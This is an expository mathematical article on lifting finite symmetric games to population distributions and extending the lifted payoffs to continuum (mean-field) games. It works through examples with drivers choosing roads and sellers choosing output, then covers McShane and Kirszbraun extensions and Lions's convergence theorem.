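# From finitely many players to a continuum: how symmetric games are lifted to population distributions

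## Finite symmetric games, population distributions and games with a continuum of players

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A game is symmetric if its rules stay the same when the players swap names. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, and so are many models of crowding and of large markets. In a symmetric game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many of the other players choose each action.

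Economists and mathematicians use this fact to study very large groups by replacing the finite group with a continuum, an idealised population in which no single member has any weight. The share of people taking each action can then have any value between zero and one. A typical player faces a probability distribution instead of 999 separate opponents, which makes the problem much easier. How well the answer applies to the original thousand players depends on details of the payoffs that symmetry alone does not determine.

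### Relabelling and counting

A game with N players is symmetric if one function v gives everybody's payoff, in the form v(own action; actions of the others), and if reordering the others' actions never changes the value of v. Suppose three people sit in a circle and each cares only about what the person on the left does. The game looks the same from every seat, but it is not symmetric in this sense, because swapping two players' names changes whose action each player cares about. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, surveys the weaker notions of symmetry that would include this game, and traces the study of symmetry in games back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

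The reordering must apply only to the other players' actions. If v were symmetric in all N actions, including the player's own, then in each outcome all players would receive the same payoff, and the game would be one of pure common interest. A definition often repeated in economics mistakenly requires this full symmetry.

Ham prints a small example with three players and two actions, a and b. There are eight possible outcomes and three payoffs in each, so the full description takes 24 numbers. Symmetry cuts them to six:

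| Own action | Neither of the others plays b | One of the others plays b | Both of the others play b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If players 1 and 2 choose a and player 3 chooses b, the payoffs are 2, 2 and 3. If players 1 and 3 exchange actions, they also exchange payoffs, which become 3, 2 and 2. Each player's payoff depends only on their own action and how many opponents chose b, not on which opponents did.

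The *empirical distribution* of a group is the share of its members taking each action. In symbols it is (1/N)(δ₁ + … + δ_N), where δᵢ is a point mass, a distribution that puts everything on the action of player i. Since the counts of the others determine the payoff, and the shares determine the counts, one can write the payoff as F(x, m), with x the player's own action and m the empirical distribution of the others. This rewriting is *population lifting*. In Ham's example F(a, m) equals 2 when half of the others play b. (Confusingly, "lift" also names the reverse step: Bertucci (2026), in *Analysis on spaces of measures*, lifts a function of distributions to a function of random variables, whose value at a random variable is the original function's value at that variable's distribution.)

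The same rewriting works when players have *states*, such as healthy or infected, that change over time. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, require that a player's next state depend on their own current state and, symmetrically, on the states of the others. They include the player in the empirical distribution, whereas other authors leave the player out. The choice matters little, because a player who knows their own state and the size of the group can compute either distribution from the other.

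Population lifting is exact for every N, even for three players, although textbooks often make it sound approximate by saying that symmetric functions of many variables are "essentially" functions of the empirical distribution. Approximation enters only when someone evaluates F at a distribution that N players cannot form.

### The grid

The *grid* is the set of distributions that N players can form. With d actions or states, each point of the grid is a list of d shares that are whole multiples of 1/N and add up to one. Each point corresponds to one way of arranging N identical stones and d − 1 dividers in a row. The dividers split the stones into d groups, some possibly empty, and each group represents the players in one action or state. Choosing which of the N + d − 1 positions hold dividers determines the distribution, so the grid has C(N + d − 1, d − 1) points, where C(n, k) is the number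 of ways to choose k things out of n. For example, three players with two actions can form four distributions, in which the share playing the first action is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The two opponents of any one player can form three distributions, which are the columns of the table above.

For 100 players and three actions, the grid has 5,151 points, while there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign actions to named players. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, store payoffs by how many of a player's opponents choose each action, which takes 15,150 numbers in this case. Together with several other improvements, this speeds up the search for equilibria roughly ten-thousandfold. Symmetric games with dozens or hundreds of players can therefore be solved without a continuum, provided there are few actions. With ten actions, the grid for 100 players has more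 than four trillion points.

As N grows, any distribution can be approximated arbitrarily closely by grid points. But no single grid contains every distribution, since a group of 101 people, for example, cannot split in half.

### Equilibrium in a finite group and in a continuum

A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategy for every player such that nobody can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman call the most that any player could gain this way the *regret*. It is zero in a Nash equilibrium and at most a stated small amount ε in an *approximate Nash equilibrium*. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player picks an action at random with chosen probabilities. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, possibly a mixed one. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) points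 out that this is a special case of a theorem in John Nash's original paper.

In the continuum, a *representative player* replaces the individual players. This player faces a population distribution m, cannot affect it, and picks a best action against it. In a *mean-field equilibrium*, m is a fixed point, meaning that the population can reproduce m when every player uses only best responses to m. For games with a single round, *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) states this condition as a requirement that the equilibrium distribution place all its mass on actions that are best against that same distribution. When states change over time, the fixed point is a path of distributions, one for each date.

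A toy example illustrates both kinds of equilibrium. Suppose N people choose between a canteen and a café. Lunch at the canteen is worth 3/4, however many people go there. Lunch at the café is worth 1 − q², where q is the share of the other people who go there. In the continuum, the café is better when q is below 1/2 and worse when q is above it. The representative player is indifferent only at q = 1/2, and is then willing to choose by tossing a fair coin. If everyone does this, q is 1/2, so this is the only mean-field equilibrium.

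When 101 people each toss a coin to choose between the café and the canteen, the share q of the other 100 who go to the café averages one half, but its fluctuation raises the average of q² from 1/4 to 1/4 + 1/400. The café is therefore worth 0.7475 on average, compared with 0.75 for the canteen. Someone who tosses the coin expects 0.74875 and could gain 0.00125 by always going to the canteen. With N people the gain is 1/(8(N − 1)), so the coin toss is an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the group. In the exact symmetric equilibrium for 101 people, each chooses the café with probability of about 0.4975. There are also equilibria without randomising, in which either 50 or 51 of the 101 go to the café. All of these are close to the continuum answer of one half, although 101 people cannot split exactly in half.

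### Where the continuum came from

Robert Aumann brought the continuum of agents into economics in the 1960s, with a model of a market in which no trader is large enough to affect prices. David Schmeidler extended the idea to games in 1973 and proved that equilibria exist under continuity conditions. He also showed that players need not randomise if their payoffs depend on the others only through the share taking each action. Andreu Mas-Colell later recast such an equilibrium as a distribution over players' characteristics and actions, which removed the need to label individual players.

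These games had only one round, but around 2005 and 2006 two groups independently studied large games that unfold over time. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions named their models *mean-field games*, after a method in physics that replaces the effects of many particles on one particle with an average effect. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, who came from control engineering, called their version the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Lions later lectured on the subject in Paris. According to *Medium-field games (continued)*, the Collège de France's summary of one year's lectures, the course covered the mathematics needed to justify letting N go to infinity, above all the behaviour of symmetric functions of very many variables.

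### How far apart two distributions are

We need a measure of change in the population before we can say that a payoff changes little when the population changes little. Two measures are in common use, and they can give very different values for the same change.

The *total variation distance* adds up, over all states, the absolute difference between the two shares. If one person out of 100 moves from the café to the canteen, one share falls by 0.01, the other rises by 0.01, and the distance is 0.02. Its largest possible value is 2. (Many authors halve it, so that it runs from 0 to 1.)

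The *transport distance*, d₁, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, if each is pictured as a heap of sand and work is the amount moved times the distance moved. If everybody arrives at 9:00 in one population and at 9:01 in another, d₁ is one minute. The total variation distance between the two is 2, the maximum, because no arrival time occurs in both. Bertucci uses point masses like these to make the general point that d₁ shrinks to zero as one mass approaches the other, while total variation stays at 2 until they coincide. Bertucci writes W₁ for d₁ and calls it a Wasserstein distance.

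Total variation thus ignores how close two different states are. This matters when states are times, prices or positions, but not when they are a few separate labels. If all the labels lie at distance 1 from one another, d₁ is half the total variation. However, a few remote outliers can dominate the transport distance d₁. In an example from Cardaliaguet, a fraction 1/n of the population is at position n and everybody else is at 0. The total variation distance between this population and one with everybody at 0 is 2/n, which tends to 0 as n grows, but d₁ equals 1 for every n.

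A distance lets us measure how sensitive a payoff is by its *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of the change in a function's value to the change in its argument. The café's payoff 1 − q² has Lipschitz constant 2, so if one of 100 other people changes plans, the value of lunch there changes by at most 2/100. The *influence of one player* is the most that a change in one player's state or action can alter another player's payoff or the probabilities of another player's next state. If the Lipschitz constant is the same for all N, this influence is at most of order 1/N.

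Some reasonable payoffs have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, √q is so steep near zero that the first person out of 100 to join raises it from 0 to 0.1. Such cases are covered by a *modulus of continuity*, a bound ω(r) on how much the value can change when the argument changes by r, which must shrink to zero as r does. For √q the bound is ω(r) = √r, so one player's influence still fades as the group grows, but more slowly than with a Lipschitz payoff.

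Other payoffs have no useful bound of either kind. Cardaliaguet's example is the maximum of the players' positions. If all N players stand at 0 and one moves to 1, the maximum jumps from 0 to 1 however large N is, while the distribution moves by only 1/N in transport distance. The function is symmetric, and one can lift it for each N, but it gives a single player an influence that no continuum model can represent.

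### Three separate questions

A finite game defines the payoff F only on its grid. Ham's six numbers do not determine what a player earns when a third of the others choose b, since two opponents cannot split that way. A continuum game requires an *extension*, a function on all population distributions that agrees with the lifted payoff on the grid. There are always many extensions, and the finite game alone does not determine which one to use.

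**Does the continuum game have an equilibrium, and only one?** With finitely many actions, continuity of F in the distribution is enough for at least one, by the same kind of fixed-point theorem that serves for finite games. Uniqueness takes more. Suppose m and m′ are both equilibria. Against m, a population cannot do better by switching from m to m′, and against m′ it cannot do better by switching to m. Adding these two inequalities gives

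Σₓ [F(x, m) − F(x, m′)] · [m(x) − m′(x)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all actions x. The *monotonicity condition* demands that this sum be negative whenever m and m′ differ, which means, roughly, that actions lose appeal as they gain followers. Under that condition two different equilibria would contradict each other. The café passes the test. If its lunches were instead worth q, against 1/2 at the canteen, people would want to follow the crowd, and there would be equilibria at q = 0, 1/2 and 1. Cardaliaguet calls the condition very strong, and doubts that many applications satisfy it together with continuity.

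Cardaliaguet proves that when F is Lipschitz, an equilibrium of the continuum game (a mean-field equilibrium) is also approximately an equilibrium of a large finite game. For any ε, once N is large enough, players who all use it as their mixed strategy are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. Cardaliaguet also shows that as N grows, symmetric equilibria of the finite games converge, at least along a subsequence, and that every such limit is a mean-field equilibrium. When there are several mean-field equilibria, however, some may not be near any equilibrium of a finite game.

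Both theorems rest on Cardaliaguet's assumption that a single function F, defined and continuous on all distributions, gives the payoffs for every N. An analyst who has only one game, with a fixed number of players, has to construct such a function.

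## Six drivers and two roads: extending one finite game

Six drivers make the same trip every morning, and each chooses road A or road B. Road B is wide and always gives a payoff of 0.5. Road A is shorter but narrow, and its payoff depends on how many of the other five drivers take it. All payoffs are between 0 and 1.

| Others on A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the others on A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
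| Payoff of A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A continuum version of this game needs a payoff for road A at every share q between 0 and 1, including shares such as 0.1 that five people cannot form.

### Lifting the payoff

A driver's payoff from taking road A is a function v of the choices of each of the other five drivers, so it has 2⁵ = 32 possible inputs. Lifting replaces v with a function f of the share q, which can take only six values. This works only if all lists of choices with the same share give the same payoff.

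To prove that they do, take two lists x and y with the same share q. Each contains A exactly 5q times and B exactly 5 − 5q times, so y is a reordering of x. In a symmetric game, reordering the others' choices leaves v unchanged. So v has the same value at x and y, and f(q) can stand for that value. The same proof works with more than two roads, because two lists with the same share on every road are also reorderings of each other.

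The proof would fail if one of the drivers had a lorry that slowed road A more than a car does. "Only the lorry is on A" and "only one car is on A" both give a share of 0.2, but the payoffs would differ, and no function of the share could equal both. (One can first average over who drives what, which is how a later example treats players who are not alike.)

The term "population lifting" comes from *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2024), a paper on how large numbers of software agents can learn to play a game by trial and error. Its definition of the grid mistakenly requires a positive number of players in every state. This would remove the shares 0 and 1 from the table above, and if there were six roads, five other drivers could not form a single grid point. The construction works as Yardim and He intend if the definition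 allows zero counts.

### The highest and the lowest extension

The payoff of A falls by 0.3 between the shares 0.4 and 0.6, which is the largest step in the table. Dividing this by the spacing of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.5. For two grid points further apart, the ratio is an average of the ratios of the steps between them, so it cannot exceed 1.5. The lifted payoff therefore has Lipschitz constant L = 1.5.

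Without further requirements, an extension could take any values between the grid points. The usual requirement is that it be no steeper than the data, which here means keeping the constant 1.5. For example, the share 0.1 is 0.1 away from both 0 and 0.2, where A's payoffs are 1 and 0.9. The payoff at 0.1 must therefore be within 0.15 of both values, which puts it between 0.85 and 1.05. The grid points further away do not narrow this range.

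The same reasoning at every share gives two formulas, in which g runs over the grid:

lowest(q) = max over g of [ f(g) − L·|q − g| ]

highest(q) = min over g of [ f(g) + L·|q − g| ]

No lower limit exceeds any upper limit. For any grid points g and h, f(g) − f(h) is at most L·|g − h|, which is at most L·|g − q| + L·|q − h|, and rearranging gives f(g) − L·|g − q| ≤ f(h) + L·|q − h|. Both functions also keep the constant L, since moving q by a distance r changes every term in brackets by at most L·r, and so changes the largest or the smallest of them by at most L·r. At a grid point, both functions equal the original payoff.

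The same argument works for a real-valued function on any subset of any space with a distance, as McShane showed in *Extension of range of functions* (1934). Hassler Whitney found the same result independently. Petrakis (2020), in *McShane-Whitney Extensions in Constructive Analysis*, derives the interval of allowed values at one new point and notes that all other extensions with the same constant lie between the lowest and highest ones. Cardaliaguet's course notes also use the highest extension, but replace L·|q − g| with ω of the distance, where ω is a concave modulus of continuity. This change extends the method to payoffs such as √q.

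The following table gives the values of the two extensions halfway between neighbouring grid points. The middle column gives the values obtained by joining neighbouring grid points with straight lines, which also keeps the constant 1.5.

| Share on A | Lowest | Straight lines | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
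| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The value 1.05 is not a valid payoff because the scale ends at 1. Clipping fixes this by replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. It never moves two numbers further apart, so the Lipschitz constant still holds, and it doesn't change the grid values because they are already in range. If the extension must also avoid 0 and 1 away from the grid, Gutev (2024), in *On real-valued functions of Lipschitz type*, clips the highest and lowest extensions and takes their average, which stays strictly between 0 and 1 there. At the share 0.1 this average is (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925.

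### How much the choice of extension matters

So six drivers and a Lipschitz constant are compatible with payoffs of 0.85, 0.925, 0.95 and 1 at the share 0.1. The disagreement has a limit. Let F and G be two extensions with the same constant L, and let g be the grid point nearest to q. F and G agree at g. On a line with spacing h, the point g is at most h/2 away from q, so each of them can have moved by at most L·h/2 on the way from g to q. Hence

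|F(q) − G(q)| ≤ L·h.

For the six drivers, this is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. That is also the influence of one driver. If a single player hardly matters, then the choice of extension hardly matters either. (With more than two roads the grid is no longer a row of points, and L·h becomes 2L times the largest distance from any distribution to the nearest grid point.)

The bound is often larger than the actual gap. Between two neighbouring grid points whose payoffs differ by s, the highest and lowest extensions are at most L·h − s apart. In the first interval this is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, the gap in the table. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the payoff falls as fast as L allows, so this is zero and every extension must follow the straight line between the two points.

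The construction does not guarantee that other features of the data are preserved. In the data, the payoff on road A falls from each grid point to the next as the road gets more crowded, but the highest extension rises between grid points before it falls again. An analyst who believes that extra traffic never helps would need to impose that as a separate condition. At the share 0.1, this would narrow the range of possible payoffs from [0.85, 1.05] to [0.9, 1].

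### The equilibria of both games

In the continuum game, both roads are in use in equilibrium only if A's payoff is exactly 0.5. The payoff crosses 0.5 between the shares 0.4 and 0.6, where every extension with constant 1.5 is the line 0.7 − 1.5(q − 0.4). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives q = 8/15, or about 0.533. All these extensions therefore have a mean-field equilibrium at 0.533, but only because the payoff happens to cross 0.5 on its steepest step. With a constant of 2, the crossing could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.55.

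With straight lines, A's payoff falls throughout, the monotonicity condition holds, and 0.533 is the only equilibrium. The highest extension has another equilibrium at q = 2/3, where A's payoff equals B's, because A's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and then drops to 0.3 between the shares 0.6 and 0.8. Yardim and He write that the formula for the extension is unimportant in their work. That is fair for their error bound, which uses only the Lipschitz constant, but less so for their learning algorithm. The algorithm's guarantee assumes the monotonicity condition, which one extension satisfies and another violates for these six drivers.

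If drivers don't randomise, the finite game is in equilibrium only when three drivers take each road. Each driver on A then shares it with two others and earns 0.7, more than the 0.5 on B. A driver who moved from B to A would share it with three others and earn only 0.4. With two or fewer drivers on A, a driver on B would gain by switching, and with four or more, a driver on A would. There are 20 such equilibria, one for each way of choosing the three drivers on A.

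The share of drivers on A is 0.5 in the finite game, close to the continuum's 0.533. The payoffs differ more, since everybody earns 0.5 in the continuum, while the drivers on A earn 0.7 in the finite game. Drivers on B cannot gain by switching to A, because each would lower A's payoff by 0.3. A continuum model leaves out this effect of a single driver on the payoff.

Now let all six drivers randomise, choosing A with probability 8/15. The number of others on A then varies around 2.67, and a driver who takes A earns on average

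(16,807 × 1 + 96,040 × 0.9 + 219,520 × 0.7 + 250,880 × 0.4 + 143,360 × 0.3 + 32,768 × 0.2) / 759,375 ≈ 0.536,

where the weights are the probabilities of 0 to 5 others on A, multiplied by 15⁵. Since B pays 0.5, a driver who follows the recommended mixture expects 0.519 and could gain about 0.017 by always taking A. The mean-field equilibrium is thus an approximate Nash equilibrium of the six-driver game with an error of 0.017. In the exact symmetric equilibrium, each driver takes A with probability of about 0.57. The spurious equilibrium at 2/3 does worse: if everyone mixes at that rate, A is worth only 0.413 on average and the mixture 0.442, so a driver gains 0.058 by always taking B.

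An error of 0.017 for six players is much smaller than the general theory guarantees. The share of the other drivers on A has a standard deviation of 0.22, and multiplying this by 1.5 shows only that A's average payoff is within 0.33 of 0.5. The actual difference is 0.036, because good and bad mornings mostly cancel out. Yardim and He's theorem on the equilibrium error uses the same kind of estimate, and it gives an error of order 1/√N for a symmetric game with a single round.

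An extension is still needed when drivers randomise. A then has an average payoff for every probability p, not just for six shares, but this average can differ from the game's payoff at the same share. When each of the other five drivers takes A with probability 0.2, A's average payoff is 0.862, whereas its payoff when exactly one of the five takes A is 0.9.

### Payoffs that are lists of numbers

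In a game that unfolds over time, we must extend the probabilities of a player's next state as well as the payoffs. Suppose a driver on road A arrives early, on time or late, with probabilities that depend on how many other drivers are on it. The lifted function now assigns each grid point a list of three probabilities.

With two roads this is easy. Straight-line interpolation between neighbouring grid points preserves the Lipschitz constant, and an average of two valid lists of probabilities is also valid. With three roads the grid becomes a pattern of triangles, and straight-line interpolation can exceed the constant. If a payoff is 1 at one corner of a triangle and 0 at the other two, the interpolated payoff falls from 1 to 0 over the height of the triangle, which is shorter than its side, so the constant rises by about 15%. McShane's formulas avoid this for a single number, but applying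 them separately to each number in a list of n can multiply the list's constant by as much as √n (Gutev 2026, *Kirszbraun's Intersection Property and Nonexpansive Extensions*).

The Kirszbraun–Valentine theorem removes this loss. If a function f maps a subset U of one Euclidean space into another with Lipschitz constant L, then f can be extended to the whole space with the same constant. Mojżesz Kirszbraun proved this in 1934, and Frederick Valentine extended it in 1945 to Hilbert spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions.

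The proof adds one point at a time. As with the share 0.1, each existing point limits how far the new value may be from the value at that point. When the values are single numbers, these limits are intervals, and if every two of several intervals overlap, they all share a point. When the values are pairs of numbers, the limits are discs, and three discs can overlap two by two without all sharing a point. Kirszbraun showed that the discs in this proof, or balls in higher dimensions, always share a point if distances between inputs and between outputs are both Euclidean.

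The theorem can fail for other distances. Gutev's survey gives an example with the three points (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), where the distance between two points is the larger of their two coordinate differences. The points are then 2 apart from one another, and each is 1 away from the origin. Mapping them to the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 2 in the Euclidean plane preserves all three distances. An extension with constant 1 would have to send the origin to a point within distance 1 of every corner. No such point exists, since even the centre of the triangle is about 1.15 away from each. This matters for games because the theorem requires Euclidean distance between population distributions, while total variation is the natural way to count how many players have moved. Converting one into the other weakens the result, as the next bound shows.

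For a long time the theorem guaranteed an extension without showing what it looks like. Azagra, Le Gruyer and Mudarra (2018), in *Kirszbraun's theorem via an explicit formula*, trace the first constructive proof they know of to 2008 and give a short formula of their own. It introduces an auxiliary list y, as long as the lists to be extended, and the function

g(x, y) = min over z of { ⟨f(z), y⟩ + (L/2)|x − z|² } + (L/2)|x|² + L|y|²,

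in which z runs over the grid and ⟨f(z), y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. (For an infinite set the minimum becomes an infimum.) The next step is to take the largest convex function that lies nowhere above g. Its slopes in the directions of y, measured at y = 0, are the entries of the extension at x.

The theorem does not guarantee that the extended lists are probabilities. For example, a list could be (0.7, 0.4, −0.1), which adds up to one but has a negative entry. Yardim and He therefore replace each extended list with the nearest valid one, here (0.65, 0.35, 0). The valid lists form a convex set, and moving two points to the nearest points of a convex set never increases the distance between them. The replacement therefore keeps the constant, and it leaves the lists at the grid points unchanged. Clipping a payoff to the range from 0 to 1 is the same operation for a single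 number.

### The influence of one player

The constant 1.5 came from inspecting a table. Yardim and He bound the corresponding constant for any finite game using C, the influence of one player, and κ (kappa), the number of combinations of state and action whose occupants matter to a given player. For a driver on A, κ is 1 because only the share on A affects the payoff. If traffic from a third road merged into A, κ would be 2.

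The bound follows from counting moves. Take two grid distributions m and m′ of the N − 1 others, and ask how many of the others must change state or action to turn one into the other. Only changes in the κ relevant shares make any difference. Adding up the absolute differences in these shares and multiplying by N − 1 gives a sufficient number of moves. Each move changes the payoff by at most C. A sum of κ absolute differences is at most √κ times their Euclidean length, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and so

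|f(m) − f(m′)| ≤ C·(N − 1)·√κ·|m − m′|.

The factor √κ comes from converting a count of moves to Euclidean distance. McShane's or Kirszbraun's theorem then extends the function from the grid to all population distributions with the same Lipschitz constant, C(N − 1)√κ.

In the main text, Yardim and He give the constant as C₂N√κ for payoffs but C₁Nκ, without the square root, for transition probabilities, where C₁ and C₂ are the influence of one player on the probabilities and on the payoffs. The proof in their appendix gives the factor (N − 1)√κ in both cases. Since κ is at least 1, √κ is never larger than κ, so the statement in the main text is true but weaker than what the appendix proves. For κ = 1, the two versions differ only in using N or N − 1. If 100 combinations matter, the main text's constant for transition probabilities has a factor of 100, while the appendix's has a factor of 10.

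For the six drivers, C₂ is 0.3, and the appendix bound is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, exactly the constant found above. The main text gives 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. (Both leave some room in Yardim and He's own units, because the Euclidean distance between two distributions over A and B is √2 times the difference in q.)

Yardim and He interpret the bound as a condition that no player dominates. If one player's influence is at most a fixed number divided by N, the constant stays bounded as the number of players N grows. When players' actions are positions in space, Cardaliaguet's corresponding condition is that the derivative of the payoff with respect to any one position is at most a fixed number divided by N. For a single game with a fixed number of players, some finite constant always satisfies each condition, though it may be too large to be useful.

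### When only an even number counts

If road A instead pays 1 when the number of other drivers on it is even and 0 when it is odd, the game is still symmetric, because reordering the other drivers does not change how many are on A. The lifted payoff at the shares 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. It changes by 1 between neighboring shares, which are 0.2 apart, so the Lipschitz constant is 5. With N drivers the constant is N − 1, the largest possible for payoffs between 0 and 1.

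The game can be both lifted and extended. With the constant 5, the only extension is a zigzag of straight lines, because every step already has the greatest slope allowed. The resulting continuum game has five mean-field equilibria, at the shares 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where the zigzag passes through 0.5.

We learn little about the six drivers from these equilibria. If everyone takes A with probability p, the number of others on A is even with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)⁵)/2, which equals one half only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 it is 0.664, and a driver who is supposed to take A with that probability gains 0.147 by always taking it. With N drivers, the lowest equilibrium of the zigzag game is at the share 1/(2(N − 1)), and the gain from abandoning it rises towards 0.184 as N grows, so adding drivers does not help. For the original road A, by contrast, the error was 0.017 with only six drivers.

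This happens because the influence of one player is 1 here for every N. In a large population, shares of 0.3 and 0.3001 describe almost the same traffic, but one can correspond to an even number of cars and the other to an odd number. The extension is well defined and has a finite constant for each N, but that constant grows without bound with the number of drivers, so the guarantees that depend on it become vacuous.

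### Other numbers of drivers

The six-driver table does not justify applying the extension of the well-behaved version of road A to twelve drivers or six hundred, even though the extension gives a payoff at every share. With twelve drivers, the shares of the others are multiples of 1/11, and only the shares 0 and 1 also occur in the table. Even at share 1, a road with eleven other drivers need not give the same payoff as a road with five.

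Two rules give the same payoffs when there are six drivers. Under the first, the payoff from choosing A depends on the share of the other drivers on A, as if the authorities widened the road in proportion to the population. Under the second, it depends on the number of other drivers on A, as if the road stayed the same width. The payoff is then 0.7 with two others on A, 0.4 with three, and 0.2 with five or more, however many drivers there are.

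With 601 drivers, the two rules give very different equilibria. Under the first rule, which draws straight lines between the table's grid points, 320 or 321 drivers take A, a share that matches the continuum answer of 0.533. Under the second, only three take A, a share of 0.005. One driver can change A's payoff by at most 1.5/600 = 0.0025 under the first rule. Under the second, that figure is still 0.3, and the Lipschitz constant has grown from 1.5 to 180.

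Both rules produce the same table for six drivers, so we cannot tell them apart by any method of extending that table. To choose between them, we need to know how the payoffs change with the number of players, which means starting from a sequence of games.

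## A market with more and more sellers: the limit of a sequence of games

Suppose N sellers offer the same good. Each chooses an output x between 0 and 1, the price is 1 minus the average output of all N sellers, and producing x costs x²/2. A seller who produces x therefore earns

x(1 − average output) − x²/2.

Unlike the six drivers' table, this rule gives the payoffs for every number of players. A single seller has less effect on the price as N grows, so the obvious candidate for a continuum game is one in which a seller has no effect on it at all. If m is the population distribution of outputs and a is its mean, the payoff is then

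F(x, m) = x(1 − a) − x²/2.

### Equilibrium for N sellers and in the continuum

In the continuum game, a seller's best output is 1 − a when the mean output is a. All sellers have the same best output, so in equilibrium a = 1 − a, and each produces 1/2.

In the finite game, a seller who raises output also lowers the price, by 1/N of the increase. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives 1 − average output − x/N − x = 0. The average is the same for all sellers, so they must all produce the same x. The equation then becomes x(2 + 1/N) = 1, so the equilibrium output is N/(2N + 1). This is the only equilibrium, even if sellers can randomise, because a seller's payoff is strictly concave in x and so has a single peak whatever the others do.

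Now suppose that all sellers adopt the continuum's answer of 1/2. If the others produce 1/2, one seller's best output is (N + 1)/(2(N + 2)), which is 1/(2(N + 2)) too low to match them. The payoff is a parabola in x with second derivative −(1 + 2/N), so a seller who stays at 1/2 forgoes

½ · (1 + 2/N) · 1/(4(N + 2)²) = 1/(8N(N + 2)).

| Number of sellers | Equilibrium output | Gain from abandoning 1/2 |
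|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.0156 |
| 10 | 0.476 | 0.00104 |
| 100 | 0.4975 | 0.0000123 |

The gain shrinks like 1/N², whereas in the canteen and café example it shrank like 1/N. Near the top of a parabola, an output that is wrong by about 1/(2N) lowers the seller's profit by only the square of that error. The error in the café example came from random fluctuation in how many others went there, which is absent here because the sellers do not randomise.

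Let m be the distribution of the other sellers' outputs and a its mean. The average over all N sellers is a + (x − a)/N, so the finite payoff is F(x, m) − x(x − a)/N. Neither x nor |x − a| exceeds 1, so the finite payoff differs from F(x, m) by at most 1/N. The next theorem guarantees that a limit exists even when, unlike here, it can't be read off a formula.

### Lions's theorem

Lions presented the theorem in his Paris lectures in 2007 and 2008. Let Q be a compact set of actions, such as the outputs from 0 to 1, and for every N let u_N be a symmetric function of N actions. The market price is such a function. Write m_X for the empirical distribution of a list X of N actions, and assume that

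- one constant C bounds every u_N, so that |u_N(X)| ≤ C for all N and X, and
- one modulus of continuity ω serves for every N, so that |u_N(X) − u_N(Y)| ≤ ω(d₁(m_X, m_Y)) for all X and Y in Q^N.

Then there are a continuous function U on all population distributions and a subsequence of the u_N along which

max over X of |u_N(X) − U(m_X)| → 0.

The convergence is uniform, meaning that for large N in the subsequence, U is a good approximation for all lists X at once. This matters for games because players may move to any action, and the approximation must still hold when they do.

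The theorem doesn't need to assume symmetry, because the second assumption already implies it, as Fiedler, Herty and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces in the mean field limit*. If Y is a reordering of X, the two have the same empirical distribution, so the distance between their distributions is 0 and u_N(X) = u_N(Y).

The proof begins by extending each u_N from its grid to all distributions with McShane's formula, using ω in place of a Lipschitz constant:

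U_N(m) = min over X in Q^N of [ u_N(X) + ω(d₁(m_X, m)) ].

This U_N agrees with u_N on the grid and is bounded by C + ω(D) for every N, where D is the largest distance between any two distributions. We may assume ω is concave, because on a bounded range every modulus of continuity lies below a concave one.

Next, U_N keeps the modulus ω. Take two distributions m and m′, and let X be a list that attains the minimum for m′. The same X is available for m, so

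U_N(m) ≤ u_N(X) + ω(d₁(m_X, m)) ≤ u_N(X) + ω(d₁(m_X, m′) + d₁(m′, m)).

A concave modulus satisfies ω(r + s) ≤ ω(r) + ω(s), so the right-hand side is at most U_N(m′) + ω(d₁(m, m′)). Exchanging m and m′ gives the same bound in the other direction.

The last step is the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which says that a sequence of functions on a compact space has a uniformly convergent subsequence if the functions share a bound and a modulus of continuity. The proof starts with a countable list of distributions that comes arbitrarily close to every distribution. The values U_N(m) at the first distribution on the list are bounded, so they converge along some subsequence. A further subsequence also converges at the second distribution, and so on down the list. The first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second, and so on form a single subsequence that converges at every distribution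 on the list. Since the space is compact, finitely many distributions on the list are enough to come within a small distance r of all others. By the shared modulus ω, two functions in the subsequence differ anywhere by at most 2ω(r) more than their largest difference at these finitely many points. Since ω(r) tends to 0 with r, the subsequence converges uniformly. The limit U is continuous with the same modulus ω, which Bertucci includes in the statement of the theorem.

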